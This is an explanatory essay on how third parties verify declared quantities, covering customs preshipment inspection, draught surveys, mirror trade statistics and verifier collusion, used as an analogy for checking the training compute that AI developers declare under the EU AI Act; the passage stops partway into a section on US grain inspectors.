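# Third-party verification of declared training compute, and when verifiers collude with those they check

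## What does it mean to verify a declared quantity?

In third-party verification, one party declares a quantity, a second checks it, and a third acts on the result. Governments use it in trade, where importers declare what they bring into a country and owe duty on the declared amount. AI regulators now face a similar problem, because some of a developer's legal duties depend on how much computation went into training a model, and the developer supplies that number. Hiring someone to check it helps only if the checker stays independent of the developer, and a persistent concern is that the two will collude.

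### One cargo and one training run

Suppose an importer buys 10,000 tonnes of rice at $400 a tonne and owes $800,000 in duty, which is 20 per cent of the rice's value. The importer is the declarant, the party that states the quantity and has a stake in the figure. The government that collects the duty is the relying authority, because it acts on the statement. If the government hires an inspection firm to weigh the rice before the ship sails, that firm is the verifier.

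In preshipment inspection (PSI), a private firm under contract to the importing country's government inspects goods in the exporting country. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008) counts 50 countries that had tried it by the end of 2000. In nearly all of those programmes, customs officials still collected the duty, and the firm only sent the government its own assessment of the goods. A verifier of this kind only provides information, so even an honest and competent one may change very little if the government ignores its reports.

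Suppose an AI company trains a language model, plans to sell access to it in the European Union, and calculates that the training took 9 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. The company is the declarant. The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the rules for such models, is the relying authority. No one yet has the role of verifier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that a regulator can compare a developer's figures with one another, but that checking them directly would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. In this example, an audit firm is the verifier. It reads the computing cluster's records and tells the Commission whether the figure is correct.

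Economists have studied this three-party relationship since the 1980s, calling the declarant the "agent", the verifier the "supervisor" and the authority that relies on the verifier the "principal". *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an early work on the subject, is about how coalitions inside a hierarchy can reduce both supervisory effort and communication.

### What an AI developer counts

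A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The EU's 2024 AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measure an amount of computation, whereas chip makers rate speed in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them. Ten thousand such chips would take just under twelve days at full speed. Real runs never reach full speed. Engineers call the share of the theoretical peak that a run reaches its utilisation, and at 40 per cent utilisation the same job takes about 29 days.

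Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, under a stated rule for what counts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should as a general rule include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples, keeps them private and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Developers need not count compute for safety tests, or for research experiments that produce only knowledge for the staff. Two developers could do identical work and honestly report different totals because they applied different rules.

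A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply or are presumed to apply. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the law as of July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above that amount is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold lacks such capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

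### Why the authority does not do its own measuring

Measuring everything would take too much work. Yang points out that uncovering customs fraud requires slow investigation, which the number of separate transactions makes particularly hard. The best place to inspect cargo is the exporter's premises, before the container is sealed, but the importing country's customs officers are not there. The EU has the same difficulty with computing clusters. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so checking them would require either cooperation from other governments or enforcement of EU law abroad.

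Verification also requires skilled staff. Inspection firms keep agents around the world for this purpose, while a poor country's customs service may lack both the staff and the skill. The European Commission is not poor, but the unit that holds its new powers over AI models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In practice, the Commission starts by requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, about model security and training data, and according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can then evaluate a model itself if the answers fall short.

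Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to checking training compute than to weighing rice. An inspector who weighs a cargo learns little about the importer's business, but one who checks training compute can learn the size and design of the model, the amount of data and how the developer runs its cluster, all of which competitors would like to know. The Commission undertakes to protect trade secrets it obtains through enforcement. Using an outside verifier doesn't remove the problem, since the developer then has to trust the verifier as well.

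Training compute is also harder to re-measure than a shipment of rice, which a sceptical customs officer can weigh again when it arrives. After a training run ends, what remains is a finished model and some records. Repeating a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost very roughly $7 million, based on a conversion that Erben and colleagues cite, and larger runs would cost correspondingly more.

### Why declarants shade their figures

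If the duty on rice is $80 a tonne, an importer who brings in 10,000 tonnes but declares only 9,000 saves $80,000.

Importers may overstate the value of goods to get money out of a country that restricts transfers abroad but allows payment for foreign goods. If an importer declares $5 million for rice that cost $4 million, they can send an extra $1 million abroad, which a cooperative supplier deposits in a foreign account. At a 20% tariff, the importer pays an extra $200,000 in duty, so the scheme works best for goods with low tariffs. *Preshipment Inspection*, a summary by the US Trade Representative's office, lists both capital flight and undervaluation among governments' reasons for hiring inspectors. An inspector therefore can't play safe by favouring the higher figure.

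AI developers have a reason to go low. Erben and colleagues warn that they may under-report in order to avoid the obligations that come with the systemic-risk label. But the incentive has a different shape from the importer's. Duty rises tonne by tonne, whereas the EU's extra obligations arrive all at once at 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose run came to 1.1 × 10^25 has to lose about a tenth of it to slip under the line. One whose run came to 5 × 10^25 would have to hide four-fifths, and one at 10^24 has nothing to gain from this threshold at all. The temptation should be strongest just above the threshold, where the lie is also smallest and hardest to spot. (This is an inference from the rule; nobody has data on how developers behave near it.)

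Developers also have a minor motive to overstate training compute. The Commission treats a company that modifies an existing model as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. An inflated figure for the original would therefore let other companies use more compute to modify it before they counted as providers.

### Error, fraud, negligence, collusion and extortion

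A figure can be wrong for several reasons, and even a correct figure can hide a crime. In every row below, the ship actually carries 10,000 tonnes.

| Case | Importer declares | Inspector reports | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error | 9,900 t | 10,000 t | The importer's scale read low |
| Misreporting | 9,000 t | 10,000 t | The importer knew the true weight |
| Careless verifier | 9,000 t | 9,000 t | The inspector never weighed the rice |
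| Colluding verifier | 9,000 t | 9,000 t | The inspector found 10,000 t and took half of the $80,000 saved |
| Extorting verifier | 10,000 t | 10,000 t | The inspector threatened to report 11,000 t, and the importer paid |

Misreporting means knowingly declaring a false quantity, so an honest error is not misreporting. Estimates of training compute leave wide room for honest error. The European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method, as long as the developer's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have estimated in good faith. A company that knows the higher number and reports the lower one is misreporting, though the two declarations look the same. Erben and colleagues add that the two standard ways of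 estimating training compute can differ by up to a factor of 2, so a discrepancy between them is weak evidence of fraud.

A careless inspector and a colluding inspector also produce identical paperwork. Collusion is an agreement, open or tacit, by which the verifier confirms a false declaration and shares in the gain. It needs a different remedy from carelessness because a colluding inspector may already be excellent at weighing rice, in which case more training would achieve nothing. The boundary between the two is blurry when the agreement is tacit. An inspector who has noticed that thorough colleagues lose clients may stop looking closely without anyone proposing it.

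Extortion is a verifier's threat to report falsely against an honest declarant unless paid. When it succeeds, both the declaration and the report are true, and the only effect is that the declarant loses money. Yang describes both bribery and extortion among customs officers. Some overlook false papers in return for bribes, while others hold up a shipment, often on the pretext of a discrepancy, until the importer pays. Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010) argue in *Bribery versus extortion* that a bribe at least penalizes someone who did wrong, whereas extortion penalizes someone who did right. They also identify a trade-off in fighting the two. Paying inspectors a bonus for every false declaration they find makes bribes less attractive, but it also makes a threat to falsely report one more valuable.

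### Evidence, payments and second measurements

How much a verifier can lie depends on the kind of evidence. Hard information is evidence that the verifier can withhold but not forge, which Baliga calls "verifiable but hideable" in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*. For example, an inspector can withhold a weighbridge ticket but can't alter the weight on it if it has a seal that customs can authenticate. Soft information is anything the person reporting it can make up, such as an inspector's claim that the rice looked second-grade.

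Much of the evidence on training compute probably falls between hard and soft. An engineer's recollection of average utilisation is soft, while a usage log that the chips signed in a way nobody could fake would be hard. An ordinary spreadsheet of chip-hours falls in between, because an auditor could not forge it convincingly alone but could do so with the developer. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) make such joint forgery central to their notion of soft information in *Bribery vs. extortion*, an earlier version of their article.

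A side payment is anything of value that the declarant gives the verifier in exchange for a favourable report. Cash is the obvious form, but a promise of next year's inspection contract has the same effect and is much harder to prosecute.

A backcheck is a second, independent measurement of something a verifier has already reported on, which the authority uses to judge the verifier. For example, a government might have another firm reweigh one in twenty of the cargoes that the first firm passed. Preshipment inspection allows a similar check. Yang explains that investigators can compare the duty owed according to the inspection report with the duty that customs collected, and look into the transactions where the two differ. A backcheck can expose both careless and colluding inspectors, but it can't distinguish between them. It won't catch successful extortion, because the extorting inspector's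 report is correct.

### A false figure and an undeclared run

Verifying a declared quantity doesn't show whether anything is missing from the declarations. Customs can check the weight of every declared cargo to the kilogram and still not know about a boat that unloads on a beach at night. Erben and colleagues similarly distinguish between reporting too low a figure for an AI training run and not reporting the run at all, which makes it an undeclared run.

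Checking a declared figure and finding undeclared runs require different work. An auditor who tests a declared figure starts with a known developer, a known run and a set of records. Someone looking for undeclared runs has to start with the computers, and ask who owns or rents enough chips for a large run and what those chips were doing. To help with this search, Erben and colleagues discuss rules that would make cloud companies identify their large customers, and a register of large computing clusters. Neither relies on the developer's own records. Even a good audit of declared runs doesn't reveal undeclared ones. It may make the problem slightly worse, because developers have more reason not to declare a run at all when false figures are riskier.

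The line between declared and undeclared compute is harder to see in EU law than it is for cargo. The duty to notify begins only at the threshold, so the company with its 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification. Its run still counts as declared, because every provider of a general-purpose model, apart from some open-source developers, has to record its training compute in technical documentation and give that to the AI Office on request. That record contains a figure that is either true or false. A developer who reports the main run but leaves out the compute used to generate practice examples has likewise declared a false total, even if each listed item is accurate.

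## How do inspectors check what a shipment contains?

An importer can pay less duty by lying about what the goods are, how much they weigh or what they cost, so a preshipment inspector has to check all three before the ship sails.

### From the importer's notice to the customs desk

The importer of the 10,000 tonnes of rice first tells the inspection firm's local office about the shipment. According to Yang, the firm then sends its own or affiliated agents in the exporting country to inspect the goods. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection* regulates these inspections and lets the exporter ask for a price check before the visit. The agents base this check on the sales contract, the exporter's provisional invoice and any application for an import licence. If they accept $400 a tonne, the firm can't reject that price later, provided the goods match the documents.

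The agents inspect the goods at the exporter's premises or at the port. They assess the quantity, the total value and the tariff class, which determines the rate of duty. Lying about the class can save more than lying about the weight. If rice pays 20 per cent duty and animal feed pays 5 per cent, an importer who declares the rice as feed saves $600,000 of the $800,000 owed, even if the declared weight is accurate.

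Many programmes then require a tamper-resistant seal on the shipping container, so that customs can tell whether anyone has opened it. Seals don't help with loose cargo, such as rice poured into a ship's hold. After finishing the inspection and receiving the final documents, the firm has five working days to issue a Clean Report of Findings, which certifies the shipment, or to explain in writing why it refuses. According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, which advises American exporters, customs in the importing country won't authorise unloading without this report.

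When the ship arrives, the importer files a customs declaration. If it gives 9,000 tonnes and the inspection firm reported 10,000, the customs officer should charge $800,000 rather than $720,000. If a bribed officer charges the lower amount anyway, the duty receipt won't match the firm's report. False figures can enter at several points:

| Document | Who produces it | Who else receives it | How it can be false |
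| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract and invoice | Exporter and importer | Inspection firm | Both state a false price and settle the difference privately |
| Weighing record | Inspector or surveyor | Inspection firm | The surveyor misreads or invents a measurement |
| Bill of lading, the receipt for the cargo | Shipping company | Exporter and importer | The company copies a false loading weight |
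| Clean Report of Findings | Inspection firm | Exporter and government | The firm certifies a figure it knows is wrong |
| Customs declaration | Importer | Customs | The importer understates the weight, value or class |
| Duty receipt | Customs officer | Importer and government | The officer knowingly charges too little |

When customs and the inspection firm disagree about a shipment, a difference in price is weaker evidence of corruption than a difference in weight. A WTO working party recommended in 1997 that customs keep final responsibility for valuing goods and treat the firm's price as technical advice, so an officer can lawfully depart from that price.

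Yang reports that programmes often exempt shipments below a minimum value from this procedure. The minimum ranges from $500 to $5,000. An importer could try to exploit the exemption by splitting a large order into small parcels. The WTO agreement doesn't extend the exemption to part shipments, but applying that rule depends on someone noticing that the parcels belong to the same order.

### Weighing a cargo by weighing the ship

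Some ports can weigh a bulk cargo on a truck scale or a conveyor belt. Otherwise, surveyors carry out a draught survey, in which they weigh the whole ship before and after loading and take the difference. A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so surveyors can work out its weight from its draught, which is how deep it sits in the water.

The surveyor reads the depth marks on both sides of the ship at the bow, the middle and the stern. Because hulls bend, the average gives extra weight to the middle:

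average draught = (bow + stern + 6 × middle) / 8

A table from the shipbuilder converts this draught into displacement, the weight of the water that the ship pushes aside. The surveyor corrects the result if the ship sits lower at one end, and then adjusts it for the density of the water. The table usually assumes sea water at 1.025 tonnes per cubic metre. A ship sinks deeper in fresher water without weighing any more, so the surveyor multiplies the displacement by the measured density and divides by 1.025. Finally, the surveyor subtracts the weight of the fuel, the fresh water and the ballast water, which the ship carries in tanks for stability.

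The UN Economic Commission for Europe published a standard method for coal in 1992, the *Code of uniform standards and procedures for the performance of draught surveys*. Under the *Draught Survey Code*, a set of instructions that appears to come from it, surveyors at the loading and discharge ports are to use the same procedure and forms, and a licensed ship's officer must witness and agree to the draught readings.

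The UK P&I Club's *Draught Surveys* (2023), a guide from a shipowners' insurer, calculates the displacement of a ship about 180 metres long, floating at a draught of 5.04 metres in water slightly fresher than seawater, with a density of 1.0185. Correcting for the water's density reduces the calculated displacement from 19,795 tonnes to 19,669 tonnes. Suppose this ship now loads the rice. The other figures below are invented.

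| | Before loading | After loading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement, assuming sea water | 19,795 t | 21,335 t |
| Displacement, corrected for density | 19,669 t | 21,200 t |
| Ballast, fuel and fresh water | 9,669 t | 1,200 t |
| Remainder: ship, stores and any cargo | 10,000 t | 20,000 t |

The remainder rises by 10,000 tonnes, which is the weight of the rice. But the ship became only 1,531 tonnes heavier, because it pumped out ballast as the rice came aboard. The cargo figure therefore depends heavily on how well the surveyor measured the ballast tanks. The UK P&I Club calls ballast measurement the main source of error in draught surveys.

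West P&I's *Inaccuracies in Draught Surveys*, a bulletin from another shipowners' insurer, shows how mud in a tank can be counted as cargo. Before loading, a surveyor assumes that a full 500-cubic-metre tank holds only sea water, when 40 cubic metres of it is mud. The survey therefore counts 35 tonnes of the mud's weight as part of the ship. After the crew pump the tank out, all 76 tonnes of mud remain, but the surveyor records the tank as empty. The other 41 tonnes are then counted as cargo.

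### What the margin of error can hide

The UK P&I Club considers a well-conducted survey in reasonable conditions accurate to within 0.5 per cent. West P&I gives a typical error of 0.5 to 1 per cent. ISO's *Copper, lead and zinc ores and concentrates* (2008), an international standard for weighing mineral cargoes, gives a wider range of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. ISO's figures are standard deviations, so if errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of surveys are off by more than the stated percentage.

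A 0.5 per cent error in measuring the rice is 50 tonnes, or $4,000 in duty, and a 1 per cent error is 100 tonnes, or $8,000. If the survey finds 10,000 tonnes, an importer who declared 9,900 can therefore blame measurement error, but one who declared 9,000 can't plausibly do so.

A colluding surveyor could also take 100 tonnes off the official figure through small errors, none of which would look outrageous. On this ship, reading the average draught one centimetre too low after loading removes about 42 tonnes. Recording the water's density as 1.0165 instead of 1.0185 removes another 42, and overstating the remaining ballast by 16 tonnes removes the last 16. Waves, layers of fresh and salt water, and badly marked sounding tapes all cause honest mistakes of these kinds.

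The saving is small for one cargo, but an importer who does this 50 times a year avoids $400,000 in duty. Repetition also makes the fraud easier to detect if the surveyor is honest, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the true weight. If each survey has a standard deviation of 1 per cent and the errors are independent, the average of 25 surveys has a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent. Declarations that average 1 per cent below the surveys would be hard to explain as honest error. If the surveyor is colluding, the declaration and the survey will both give 9,900 tonnes, and comparing them won't reveal the fraud however many cargoes there are.

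### Measuring again at the port of discharge

Another surveyor can repeat the process in reverse when the ship unloads. This lets the authority check the loading survey, and an importer who wants both surveys to show the same false figure has to corrupt two surveyors.

A single disagreement between surveys means little. If each survey has a standard deviation of 100 tonnes, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 141 tonnes, so a gap of 100 tonnes is normal. Over 25 cargoes, the average gap has a standard deviation of only 28 tonnes, so a persistent 100-tonne shortfall at loading would stand out. Even then, a gap can have an innocent explanation. For example, water drains out of wet ore during a voyage and the crew pump it overboard, so the cargo really does arrive lighter.

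The repeat measurement also has to be independent. ISO compares weights for ten shipments of mineral concentrate, averaging about 4,100 tonnes. The differences between the loading and discharge surveys had a standard deviation of 38 tonnes, while the differences between the same discharge surveys and a truck scale at the smelter had a standard deviation of 115 tonnes. Truck scales are normally more precise than draught surveys, so the discharge surveys should have agreed with the scale at least roughly as well as they agreed with the loading surveys.

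ISO's explanation is that the discharge surveyors apparently knew the weight on the bill of lading. ISO recommends keeping that figure from them until they finish. Ten shipments is a small sample, and spillage or moisture loss between the port and the smelter may explain some of the scatter. But ISO's explanation is plausible even without bribery, because a surveyor who knows the expected weight may recheck a result only when it is surprising.

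This partly conflicts with the *Draught Survey Code*, which recommends using the same people when a ship loads or unloads at several ports. Someone who works the same way each time will produce more consistent figures, but they may also repeat their own mistakes, and they have a reason not to expose a false figure they reported earlier.

### Comparing two countries' trade statistics

Governments can also look for fraud without measuring any cargo. *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* (Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier, 2023) explains how to compare one country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports of the same product over the same period. Suppose one country records exporting 500,000 tonnes of rice to another, whose customs service records only 430,000 arriving. At a duty of $80 a tonne, the duty on the missing 70,000 tonnes would be $5.6 million.

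Records for other products may help explain the gap. If the importing country also records 70,000 tonnes more animal feed than its partner shipped, importers may be declaring rice as feed. If there is no such surplus, they may be understating weights or smuggling. Geourjon and colleagues recommend using the most detailed product categories available, because gaps can cancel out within a broad category. Unlike a draught survey, comparing trade records can reveal undeclared cargoes.

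Comparing values takes more care because export statistics normally give the price of goods at the port of departure, while import statistics add insurance and freight. If those cost $40 a tonne, honest records would show rice at $400 in the exporting country and $440 in the importing country, and a perfect match at $400 would be suspicious. Quantities can also differ for innocent reasons. A ship may leave in December and arrive in January, or a cargo may pass through a third country that one side lists as its destination. A gap in values or quantities is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud.

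Mirror data is useful mainly because importers don't control the foreign figures, and exporters usually have little reason to lie to their own customs service. But if an importer inflates a price to move money abroad and the supplier declares the same false price at home, the two sets of statistics agree, and comparing them won't reveal the fraud.

Geourjon and colleagues report encouraging results from African customs services that the IMF has helped to use the method. One unnamed service attributed 15 per cent of the duties it recovered after clearance to audits prompted by a mirror-data gap. That figure is the service's own, and it doesn't show how much the same auditors would have recovered with different targets. Grigoriou, Kalizinje and Raballand, in *How helpful are mirror statistics for Customs reform?*, add that the gaps can help identify risky inspectors as well as risky importers.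 Gaps may also reflect political protection. Rijkers and colleagues found larger gaps in Tunisia for importers close to political power, according to ICTD, a research centre on taxation.

### What the WTO agreement requires

The WTO agreement took effect in 1995 and applies to all WTO members. It mostly protects exporters from slow, arbitrary or intrusive inspectors, and does less to protect importing governments from inspectors who collude.

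The agreement requires governments to ensure that inspection firms have procedures to avoid conflicts of interest with companies whose goods they inspect, with related companies, and with the firms' own other divisions, but it doesn't specify those procedures. The 1997 working party recommended that firms not inspect products in which they have a commercial interest, and that governments avoid fee structures that create conflicts.

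Inspection firms must treat what they learn as confidential unless it is already public. They may share it with the government that hired them, but only as far as customs, import licensing, payment or currency control normally requires. They can't demand details of patented or undisclosed manufacturing processes, or ask about production costs or profits. They may ask for an exporter's contracts with its suppliers only if they can't carry out the inspection without them.

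An inspector who doubts the $400 price has to compare it with the price of identical or similar rice sold from the same exporting country at about the same time, allowing for differences such as order size, quality and delivery terms. The exporter must have a chance to explain the price. The inspector can't use the cost of production or export prices from another country. These limits protect exporters from arbitrary decisions, but they also exclude evidence that might expose a false price when several exporters misreport in the same way.

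An exporter who disputes an inspection firm's decision first appeals to the firm, and after two working days either side can request independent review. The firm chooses one panel member from a list that inspection firms nominate, the exporter chooses one from an exporters' list, and an independent trade expert chairs the panel. The panel must decide within eight working days, and its decision binds both sides. When the International Trade Administration wrote its guide, nobody had ever brought a case. Exporters gave as reasons the cost, fear of retaliation, and doubt that a ruling would bind the firm in future. Even if exporters used the panel often, it would probably reveal little collusion, since an exporter who benefits from a false report has no reason to dispute it.

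The WTO's later Trade Facilitation Agreement bars members from requiring preshipment inspection for tariff classification and customs valuation, though developing countries follow their own schedules for ending the practice. Governments may still require inspections for other purposes, such as checking quantity, but the agreement discourages new requirements.

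## How well did hired inspectors perform?

The Swiss inspection company Société Générale de Surveillance (SGS) devised preshipment inspection of imports for governments and sold the first programme to Indonesia, which started it in 1985. Yang counts 13 countries with active programmes in 1990 and 34 in 1995. A handful of European firms did nearly all the work. They typically charged about 1 per cent of the value of the goods, with a minimum of around $250 a shipment, and he estimates that they earned about $500 million a year from these inspections in the 1990s. For the 10,000 tonnes of rice, worth $4 million, the fee would be $40,000. At a duty of $80 a tonne, the inspection pays for itself if it stops the importer from hiding 500 tonnes.

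Preshipment inspection programmes covered only about 2 per cent of world trade, according to a 1995 World Bank paper cited in Rome's *The Background Requirements and Future of the GATT WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*. But the countries that used them accounted for nearly half of all trade in Sub-Saharan Africa, excluding South Africa.

### Duty collections before and after

Governments that hired inspectors were poorer than those that didn't, and had more corrupt bureaucracies according to a survey measure. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore mislead. Yang instead compares each country with its own past, using data on 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000. Of the 50 that had tried inspection by then, only 19 had usable duty records from both before and after their programmes began. The others mainly help to estimate what would have happened to duties anyway. In simplified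 form, his equation is:

ln(import duties) = a × PSI + b × ln(other taxes) + country effect + year effect + country trend

PSI equals 1 if a country had an active programme for at least half the year, and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, the year effect removes shocks that hit all countries at once, and the trend allows each country's duties to grow or shrink at their own steady rate. After these adjustments, *a* measures the change in duties that accompanies inspection.

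Yang estimates *a* at 0.23 over the life of a programme, which means duties were about 26 per cent higher. When he separates newer programmes from older ones, he gets 0.20 for the first five years and 0.43 after that. Different versions of the equation give between 0.14 and 0.28 for the first five years, so he summarises the rise in duties as 15 to 30 per cent.

Economic growth or a new, more honest government probably doesn't explain the rise in duties, because either should also have raised income and consumption taxes, which hardly changed when inspection started. Average tariff rates hardly changed either. Duties in the countries that adopted inspection had been roughly flat for the nine years before it started, so they were probably not just recovering from an unusually bad spell.

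Inspection might look more effective than it was if a reforming finance minister hired inspectors and dismissed corrupt customs officers in the same year. Yang finds that governments were more likely to start inspection in the year after a new finance minister arrived. To account for this, he divides each of the 19 countries' histories into "policy regimes", periods in which the national leader, the finance minister and the head of customs all stayed the same. Indonesia had nine between 1980 and 2000, even though Suharto ruled for most of that time. Yang gives each regime its own fixed effect, so the estimates come only from changes within a regime. The estimate for the first five years rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and the one for later years falls from 0.43 to 0.32. The margins of error are too wide to show that either really changed, but at least the early effect doesn't disappear.

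Yang also looks for the fraud itself, using a version of the mirror-data method. He divides a country's recorded imports by the exports that its trading partners recorded sending there. If importers understate values, this ratio falls. It rose by about 7 per cent in the first five years of inspection, although the improvement didn't last. To detect misclassification, he compares the ratios for 82 groups of products. Misclassification lowers the ratio for one product and raises it for another, which spreads the ratios apart. They moved closer together after inspection began. These two tests are weaker evidence than the rise in duties, because only nine countries had the data for them from both before and after inspection.

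### The cost of hired inspection

For the cost comparison, Yang takes the lowest of his estimates:

| Per $100 of imports | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Duty collected before inspection | $15.25 |
| Duty collected with inspection | $17.54 |
| Extra duty | $2.29 |
| Fee, at 1 per cent on $90 of inspected goods | $0.90 |

The extra duty collected is about 2.6 times the inspection fee. This ratio covers only one government's revenue and spending, and leaves out the effects of inspection on consumer prices and on customs officers who lose their bribes.

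The ratio depends heavily on how high duties were before inspection. If inspection costs $0.90 per $100 of imports and raises collections by 15 per cent, it breaks even for a country that was already collecting about $6 per $100. A country with low tariffs would lose money even if its inspectors were just as honest and competent.

### What the comparison cannot rule out

Customs services may have made other improvements alongside inspection under the same minister, such as installing computers or moving corrupt officers. Yang had data on tariff rates but not on how customs offices were organised. He also points out that successful ministers may keep their jobs longer, so looking within policy regimes could exaggerate the effect. He treats the large effect in later years as speculative, because duties jumped in about the eighth year of the programmes, roughly when other taxes also rose.

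Duty collections are also weak evidence of how honest the inspectors were. Suppose an importer used to declare 8,000 of the 10,000 tonnes and, after inspection starts, bribes the inspector to certify 9,500. The government collects $120,000 more, and the programme looks like a success in national statistics, even though the report on every cargo is false. Yang's results are good evidence that hiring inspectors raised revenue on average, but they can't show how often inspectors colluded.

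### Importers who moved to unchecked channels

An importer facing a stricter check can stop cheating or cheat somewhere else. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, a separate study of the Philippines, Yang (2008) models this choice and tests the model on records of individual shipments.

In the model, an importer who owes duty *D* hides a share *s* of the goods. This saves *D* × *s* but costs *F* + *v* × *s*². *F* is the fixed cost of setting up the scheme, and *v* determines how quickly the risk and trouble grow as the importer hides more. The most profitable share to hide is *D* / 2*v*, which gives a profit of *D*² / 4*v* − *F*.

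Suppose, using invented figures, that importers can split their goods into parcels too small for inspection, which costs nothing to set up and has a *v* of $50,000. They can also route goods through a duty-free zone, which costs $20,000 to set up and has a *v* of $40,000. The government then makes splitting harder, which doubles the *v* of splitting to $100,000.

| Method | Importer owing $80,000 | Importer owing $40,000 |
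| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting, before the change | Hides 80%, gains $32,000 | Hides 40%, gains $8,000 |
| Splitting, after the change | Hides 40%, gains $16,000 | Hides 20%, gains $4,000 |
| Duty-free zone | Hides 100%, gains $20,000 | Hides 50%, loses $10,000 |

Both importers start by splitting their shipments. After the change, the smaller one keeps splitting and hides half as much as before, as the government hoped. The larger one moves to the zone and hides everything. A crackdown on one method can therefore increase cheating among the importers who owe the most, if the alternative is expensive to set up but cheap to run.

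The Philippines made a change of this kind in 1990. At the time, only goods from nine Asian countries and territories had to be inspected, and shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt. Importers exploited the exemption by splitting orders or understating values. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May and to $500 in November. Importers could still avoid inspection by sending goods to an export processing zone, where licensed manufacturers could bring in materials duty-free. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market.

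Since the new limits didn't affect goods from the rest of the world, Yang uses those as a control group:

| Share of imports by value | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000, inspected origins | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000, other origins | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Export processing zones, inspected origins | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Export processing zones, other origins | 5.2% | 5.7% |

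In his regressions, the share of imports in the newly inspected size range fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the control group, while the share going to the zones rose by 2.7 points. Across all the exempt channels, he can't rule out that duty avoidance stayed the same. The shift to the zones was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, which fits the model. This pattern also makes it unlikely that importers only wanted to avoid inspection delays, which would have been just as annoying for low-tariff goods.

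Some of the shift may have been legal. A manufacturer that had been evading duty on its materials could move its factory into a zone and owe no duty, though the government would still lose the revenue.

Yang estimates that the lower limits cost the Philippine government about $37 million over 15 months. The government collected $21.9 million in extra duty on small shipments but lost $33.3 million to the zones. It also paid $28 million to inspect almost 125,000 small shipments, at a minimum of $225 each, even though some were worth little more than $500. Those fees alone exceeded the extra duty, so the change would have lost money even if nobody had moved to a zone.

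These results don't contradict Yang's cross-country study. In the Philippines, he examined the tightening of an existing programme rather than its introduction. That programme then covered less than half of imports. Most programmes with available figures covered 80 to 90 per cent, which left importers fewer ways to avoid inspection. The Philippines extended inspection to essentially all imports in March 1992.

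### Why other studies disagree

Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga (2006), in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, studied three countries that introduced inspection. They found that under-invoicing (declaring too low a value) fell in the Philippines but rose in Argentina and Indonesia. Their theoretical model allows for both outcomes, because inspection gives the government new information but also changes what importers and customs officers can gain by colluding.

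The Indonesian result probably depends on details of the method, because Cadot, Ansón and Olarreaga (2003) reported no significant effect there in an earlier version of the same work. The estimated effects for Argentina and the Philippines had the same sign in both versions, so Argentina is the stronger example of inspection failing.

All three countries are among the 19 behind Yang's average. An average increase of 15 to 30 per cent could still include a few countries where inspection did nothing or made matters worse. The studies also measure different things. An importer who moves goods into a processing zone may declare their value accurately and still pay no duty, so under-invoicing and revenue both fall. This could explain why the Philippines looks like a success in one study and a failure in another.

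How governments set up their programmes may also matter. In Argentina, importers could choose among six inspection firms, while many African governments gave one firm a monopoly. A firm that competes for importers' business has a reason to be lenient. However, three countries are far too few to show that this caused the Argentine result.

Governments also differed in whether they used the reports, and even an accurate report changes little if nobody acts on it. Johnson (2001), in *Committing to Civil Service Reform*, argues that inspection works best where customs already performs fairly well, because it makes evaders cheaper to catch. He expects inspection to be more of a fiscal burden than a cure if a government tries nothing else. If he's right, countries with weak customs services, which needed inspection most, were the least able to benefit from it.

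Some of the evidence since then is encouraging. Chalendard, in a working paper for ICTD, found that inspection significantly reduced discrepancies in trade statistics. But most of this research is about what happened to trade and revenue after inspectors arrived, not whether the inspectors told the truth. Most of what the public knows about their honesty comes from scandals.

### American grain inspectors in the 1970s

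The best-documented scandals involve grain and oil inspection rather than the customs programmes. Under a 1916 law, the US Department of Agriculture licensed the inspectors who graded American grain for export, but most worked for state agencies, boards of trade or private companies. The grain trade paid for the inspections.

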